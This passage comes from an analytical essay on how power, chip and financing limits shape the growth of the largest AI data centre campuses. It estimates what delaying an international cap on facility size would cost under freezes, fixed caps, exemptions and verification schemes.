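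Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also think that buyers have worked around the shortage of large turbines more easily than many feared. They expect American data centre additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. Levitt and Giuffre, in *Navigating US data center energy demand*, write that limits on the grid don't mean demand will go unmet, and that suppliers who can deliver quickly without the grid will earn a premium.

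CSIS, however, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on the expansion of American computing. Sceptics point out that developers have completed only about 30% of the gas plants they proposed in the past. Most of the largest campuses have also missed their planned dates, and the grid is running out of spare capacity.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that headroom will vanish, and so expect more on-site power. A sceptic could cite the same forecast as a reason to expect fewer data centres. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that the United States has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to the sites.

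Most of this dispute is about national totals, which are a poor guide to the size of the largest site. CSIS is concerned with the nation's computing capacity, and the forecast of 84 GW covers all American data centres. Companies could add 84 GW in a year by building 84 campuses of 1 GW each. A shortage could also halve the total and still leave the richest buyer with enough power for a 5 GW campus.

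The completion rate shows the difference well. Suppose developers propose five campuses of 5 GW and each has a 30% chance of completion. On average they would finish one and a half, so the total would fall 70% short of the plans. But the chance that they finish at least one is:

1 − 0.7^5 = 83%

This overstates the chance, because the projects compete for the same turbines, transformers and workers, so a year that sets one back is likely to set back the others. It also doesn't account for when the campus opens. Still, a low completion rate reduces the size of the largest site much less than it reduces the total.

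Delays are a better argument for expecting the largest site to be smaller. If every candidate is a year late, the largest site at the end of 2030 will be a third to two-fifths smaller than it would otherwise be, no matter how many campuses developers eventually finish. The two sides do disagree about delays, because those who trust on-site power expect it to let the buyer control the schedule. Colossus 2 supports their view, but Project Jupiter shows that a company can order its own plant and still have to wait for a pipeline.

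Before 2030, power seems to limit how fast a single site can grow more than how large it can get. A rich company can bring several gigawatts to one site by then, but only if it has started by about now.

### Chips, money and reasons to spread out

Chip supply, as well as power, could keep a campus below 8 GW. With 2028 chips, a site that large would hold about 16 million H100-equivalents. Customers worldwide had received about 15 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chip production has grown quickly since then, but demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026). The owner of an 8 GW campus would have to secure a large share of new chips and put most of them in one place. A 3 GW site would need 6 million, which seems more feasible for a company like Meta or Microsoft.

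Money is a weaker limit for now. In August, a case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing. But in June, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. These companies will increasingly have to borrow, so a fall in investors' confidence could stop a large project sooner than a shortage of turbines would.

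Renting 8 GW at $11 billion per gigawatt would cost $88 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on computing at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, enough to rent about 3.6 GW at that price. Its spending has been quadrupling each year, so it could soon afford an 8 GW campus if its revenue kept up.

A company with the money and the chips might still prefer several sites to one. In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI described how a company could spread a 10 GW training run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. They expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Once a campus reaches that size, though, an owner facing a three-year wait for the next gigawatt there can build it where power is available sooner and link the two sites by fibre.

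## What it costs to delay a cap when power limits growth

The cost of delaying a facility cap depends on how the agreement sets its limit.

A freeze sets the cap at the size of the largest site on the day the agreement takes effect. The American bill to stop new data centres would do roughly this within one country. If the largest site grows by a factor of *g* each year, a delay of *d* years multiplies the cap by:

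g^d

If the largest site doubled every year, a six-month delay would raise the cap by 41% and a three-year delay would raise it eightfold.

A fixed cap is a limit that negotiators choose beforehand, such as 1 GW of IT power. The limit stays the same if governments wait, but more sites have time to exceed it. The cost of delay is the number of sites above the limit when governments agree, and the value of the capacity their owners would have to give up. Governments could exempt those sites, but then the cap wouldn't limit the sites that worried them most.

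Inspectors also have less time to notice a forbidden training run at a larger site. At full speed, Colossus 2 would reach Aguirre's training limit in about eight days, and Hyperion, at its larger planned size, would reach it in just over two.

### The cost under a freeze

| Growth rate used | Cap after a one-year delay | Cap after a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, past record (3.3 a year) | 3.3 times as high | 10.9 times |
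| Computing capacity, expected to early 2028 (about 2.2 a year) | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |
| IT power, expected to May 2028 (about 1.7 a year) | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

The two-year figures use unrounded rates. For expected computing capacity, Epoch AI had the record rising from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, a year and a half later:

(3.7 ÷ 1.1)^(1 ÷ 1.5) = 2.24

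2.24² = 5.0

The same calculation for power gives 1.68 a year and 2.8 over two years.

The top row is best read as a ceiling, because Epoch AI reviewed every known site that could take the record and concluded that the record was unlikely to grow faster than its past trend through 2028. The bottom row is probably a little high. If the record grows 1.5-fold a year, the rate measured from Colossus 2's newer figure, a two-year delay would raise the level of a freeze from 1.2 GW to about 2.8 GW.

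Slower growth therefore roughly halves the factor by which the largest campuses grow during a two-year delay. For computing capacity, the factor falls from 10.9 to 5.0. For power, it falls from 5.3 to 2.8, where the higher figure assumes that power keeps growing at its past rate of 2.3 times a year. Limited electricity supply may explain only part of this slowdown, since owners have also redesigned campuses and waited for chips.

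### Why the date matters more than the average

The record rises in steps, whenever an owner opens a large new building or campus, but the formula assumes a smooth rise. The next table is based on the construction schedules instead. Its last row uses the larger plan for Hyperion.

| Cap agreed | Largest site (H100-equivalents) | Compared with December 2026 | The same at a steady 2.2 a year | Largest site by IT power | Sites above 1.5 GW |
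|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 GW | 0 |
| September 2027 | 1.8 million | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 GW | 1 |
| January 2028 | 3.7 million | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 to 1.6 GW | 1 or 2 |
| July 2028 | 4.5 million | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 GW | 3 or 4 |
| December 2028 | 5.2 million | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.3 GW | 5 |

A nine-month delay would raise the level at which a cap freezes computing capacity by about a fifth, entirely because of one expansion of Colossus 2 that should be finished by early spring. Waiting from then until September 2027 would not raise the cap further. Waiting another four months would double it, because Goodnight, QTS Cedar Rapids and Hyperion are all due to open by January 2028. The average rate of growth therefore overstates the effect of a nine-month delay and does not show the jump that follows.

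A freeze set in megawatts would have a longer pause in growth, because the power record should stay near 1.5 GW from early 2027 until around the start of 2028. The largest jump comes in the spring, when Microsoft finishes Fairwater Wisconsin. QTS Cedar Rapids could take the computing record without breaking the power record. It should more than double Colossus 2's present computing capacity, but it isn't among the five largest sites by planned power, so it should have less than 1,531 MW.

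Negotiators can't rely on the exact months. Epoch AI gives a margin of three months either way even for the opening dates of past record holders, and considers future sites more likely to open late than early. Late openings would lengthen the pause, but existing sites can also expand during it, as Colossus 2 already has.

In the last row, the schedule gives a lower figure than steady growth, partly because the list of sites for late 2028 is incomplete. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. A nine-month delay would mostly let companies finish sites they have already started, while a two-year delay would give a company time to choose a new site and build the largest campus yet before governments agree on a cap.

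### Sites above a fixed cap

Two sites, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, now have more than 1 GW of IT power, and none has more than 1.5 GW. If their owners keep to their plans, five sites should have more than 1.5 GW by the end of 2028, and at least six should have more than 1 GW, counting OpenAI's 1.4 GW site in Shackelford County. The table shows the value of the capacity above each limit, using Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

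| Limit on IT power | Sites above it now | Capacity above it now | Sites above it at the end of 2028 | Capacity above it at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 2 | 0.28 GW ($11 billion) | At least 6 | 4.9 GW ($187 billion) |
| 1.5 GW | 0 | None | 5 | 2.0 GW ($77 billion) |

In two years, the capacity above a 1 GW limit would grow about seventeenfold, while the power of the largest site would not quite double. The limit is close to the size of today's largest sites, so only a small part of each is above it now, but nearly everything their owners add will be. For a fixed cap just above or below the present record, the growth rate of the largest site therefore greatly understates the effect of delay.

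The counts also depend on the computing density assumed and on what the agreement treats as one campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects about 2,900 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the New Mexico campus. At that density, QTS Cedar Rapids would need about 1.2 GW, making it a seventh site above 1 GW. If the agreement counted adjoining properties together, Oracle's and Microsoft's neighbouring sites in Abilene would form a campus with about 1.5 GW of IT power, right at the higher limit.

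Some of these sites will be late. Epoch AI expected five campuses to pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026, and three have done so. If the same share of the five sites due to pass 1.5 GW by the end of 2028 did so on time, only three would reach that size by then.

The owners would lose only part of the value of the capacity above the limit. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of each gigawatt, and an owner could move them to smaller sites. For the 4.9 GW above a 1 GW limit, that leaves about $59 billion of buildings, land and utility works with no permitted use. But the servers would need other halls with spare electricity, so the power shortage that slows the largest sites would also make it more expensive to shrink them.

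Hyperion could add much more. Meta has raised the site's infrastructure budget from $10 billion to $50 billion, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). At $12 billion per gigawatt for everything except computers, that would pay for 4.2 GW of IT power. A site with 5 GW of facility power could run the same amount at an efficient ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.2. A campus that size would have about $100 billion of capacity above a 1.5 GW limit, more than the five sites in the table have combined. Meta expects the project to bring large local tax revenues, so Louisiana's officials would also have a reason to oppose a cap.

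### Better chips on the same power supply

Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by 40% a year. At that rate, even if the largest site gained no power for two years, its owner could roughly double the site's computing capacity by replacing the chips.

SpaceXAI could refit Colossus 2 with new servers without a new turbine, permit or grid connection. If the campus matched the computing power per megawatt planned for Stargate New Mexico, its present 1,246 MW could run about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times as many as now. The servers would cost about $32 billion at Epoch AI's rate.

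Better chips are a serious reason not to delay a freeze on computing capacity, because capacity would at least roughly double during a two-year delay even if power limited growth. They are a weaker reason not to delay a cap in megawatts, because they don't raise the number of megawatts. They do raise the amount of computing that a megawatt cap permits, but they would do that just as quickly after governments agreed on one. To hold computing capacity constant, a megawatt cap would have to fall by about 29% a year.

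### Growth spread over more sites

Scarce power may also lead companies to build more sites instead of larger ones. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add about 50 GW of data centre capacity in 2027, when growth in the record size of a single site should pause. It identifies more than 24 GW of new capacity at 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, an average of about 0.6 GW each. The investor Brad Gerstner considers the forecast too high and expects about 25 GW, which would still equal about twenty sites like today's Colossus 2.

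Longer-term plans are similar. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with about 50 GW of projected capacity. The average is a little over 0.5 GW, so a 1 GW cap would not constrain a typical one.

Total AI computing capacity and the capacity of the largest single site have so far grown at the same pace. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will gradually slow towards 2.5 times a year, which is still faster than the 2.2 times expected for the largest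 site. Over two years, the total would grow more than sixfold and the largest site about fivefold.

None of this raises the cost of delaying a cap meant only to limit the largest site. It matters if the cap is also meant to hold back AI computing as a whole, because slower growth in the largest site would be a poor sign that total computing is slowing. It matters even more for a low fixed cap. Aguirre's ceiling is equivalent to about 100 MW of H100s, while the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database average about 160 MW. Under such a cap, the cost of delay depends mostly on how many ordinary campuses companies build, and a shortage of power for 2 GW sites does little to reduce that number.

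Companies could also ease local power limits by linking sites that are too far apart to count as one campus, as EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, suggests. According to Epoch AI, linked campuses are still uncommon, and companies have demonstrated them only with less computing capacity than the largest sites have. Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses, in Georgia and Wisconsin, together have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Linked as one cluster, they would rank second in the world without any new power. A cap on each property would not limit this kind of growth. A cap that counted linked chips together would, but the cost of delaying it would have to be estimated separately, based on how quickly companies connect their sites.

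### Orders and leases signed before the agreement

The pause in 2027 applies only to computers that are running, and construction will continue throughout it. If governments agreed in September 2027 to freeze the largest site at 1.8 million H100-equivalents, QTS Cedar Rapids would be about two months from opening with nearly twice that capacity. Its owner and customers would already have spent most of the money and would press hard for an exemption.

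An agreement that exempted every site under construction would lose most of the benefit of the pause. The limit under a freeze signed today would rise from 1.2 GW to at least 2.3 GW, because Fairwater Wisconsin would be exempt. If Meta started its larger expansion before the agreement, the exemption could raise the limit to more than 4 GW. The limit would therefore depend on when companies begin construction rather than when they switch on the computers.

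The commitments are growing quickly. Between January and mid-October 2026, tenants signed slightly under $1 trillion of data centre leases that they can't cancel, or about $100 billion a month, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Most of that money isn't for record-sized sites, but it gives developers and lenders a reason to resist a cap that might later apply to them. On-site power orders for AI are also large. If the plants that Holbrook and colleagues count for the second quarter of 2026 need as much spare capacity as the one in Shackelford County, they could run about 12 GW of computers and would cost around $60 billion.

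Power equipment is the easiest of these commitments to undo. A developer with a spare turbine slot can often sell it for more than the original price, and truck-mounted engines can move to another site. Hyperion's gas plants belong to Entergy, which could sell their output to other customers, though perhaps for less than Meta would pay. Buildings and non-cancellable leases are harder to undo. A company that orders 3 GW of generation is therefore not committed to a 3 GW campus, but it is more likely to build one.

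The objection is strongest against a freeze, because nobody knows in advance what size it will allow. Companies that expected a freeze would have a reason to rush, which would raise the growth rate during the talks. Scarce power limits how much they could speed up, since few can get a large turbine early at any price. Governments could publish a fixed cap long before the treaty was ready. An owner who then ordered a larger plant would know the risk and have a weaker claim to compensation. Publishing the cap would have little effect, however, if nobody believed it.

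### Plants that avoid the grid

On-site generation weakens the power limit. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas plants that developers plan as dedicated supply for data centres, far more than they will finish.

Delivery times matter more here than the national totals. Given the delivery times that Pandey and colleagues found for piston engines, a company that already has a permit and gas could order engines today and have them running within a two-year delay of the cap. The grid is therefore an obstacle to a well-prepared company for a year or two, about as long as the delay during which power limits are supposed to keep growth small.

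If on-site plants brought growth in power back to its past rate of 2.3 times a year, the largest campuses would grow 5.3-fold in power during a two-year delay to a megawatt freeze, instead of 2.8-fold. Combined with better chips, the same growth in power would multiply computing capacity by about 3.2 a year. Computing capacity would then grow just over 10-fold during a two-year delay to a freeze on it, nearly the same as in the top row of the first table, so the benefit of slower growth in power would be lost.

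A complete return to past growth by 2028 looks unlikely, given the permit and pipeline delays at sites such as Project Jupiter. On-site power makes the dates less certain, because a company that already has equipment and gas can move faster than any utility. The objection applies more directly to caps in megawatts than to caps on computing, because an owner with plenty of power still has to obtain chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips could replace power as the main shortage in 2027 or 2028.

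### The case for waiting

Delaying a cap has some value if negotiators use the time to write a better agreement. If only one of the United States and China accepted a cap, the largest sites in the other country could keep growing. An agreement signed before anyone knew how to check compliance might fail in its first dispute. Governments lose less by taking the time to avoid these failures when the largest site grows slowly.

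Delaying a cap might be worthwhile if it leads to better verification. If inspectors had only outside estimates of IT power, an owner could exceed a megawatt cap by up to 40% without clear evidence of a violation. The largest site grows by that much in five months at the past rate of 2.3 times a year, or in eight months at 1.7 times a year. If another six months of talks produced an agreement to install meters and admit inspectors, the delay would be worth it at the slower rate but not quite at the faster one.

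Choosing a better threshold could also justify a short delay. Negotiators have to decide whether to count megawatts or chips, what numerical precision to use when rating a chip, and whether two linked campuses are one site. A mistake in the definition could do more harm than a few months of growth. For example, if a 1 GW cap ignored links between sites, a company could build three 0.9 GW campuses and join them by fibre, and inspectors would have three sites to watch instead of one.

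These benefits are greatest if governments sign a freeze in megawatts before the end of 2027, when the cap would be only about a quarter higher than one signed today. The benefits are smaller for a freeze on computing capacity, which must be in place by about September 2027 to avoid the jump. The case is weakest for a fixed cap of 1 GW, because every addition to Colossus 2 or New Carlisle is already above the limit, and for very low caps, because the number of ordinary campuses keeps growing.

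Governments could also partly avoid this choice by agreeing early on a provisional cap. A limit of 2.5 GW of IT power would be above every site in Epoch AI's database, including those under construction, so no owner would have to remove equipment. It would still stop the 4 to 5 GW campuses that Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX hope to build. Negotiators could spend the next two years on meters and definitions while no site exceeded 2.5 GW. Lowering the cap later would be hard, because several sites would be close to it by then. Companies planning larger sites would oppose the cap now, even though they have not built those sites.

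How much a delay matters depends mainly on the size at which a site becomes dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger begins at 5 GW can accept a year of talks, since nobody is likely to finish a campus that large before 2029. MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of compute that Colossus 2 could perform in about 11 minutes at full speed. For people who share that view, the largest sites are already far too big, and slower growth doesn't make waiting safe.
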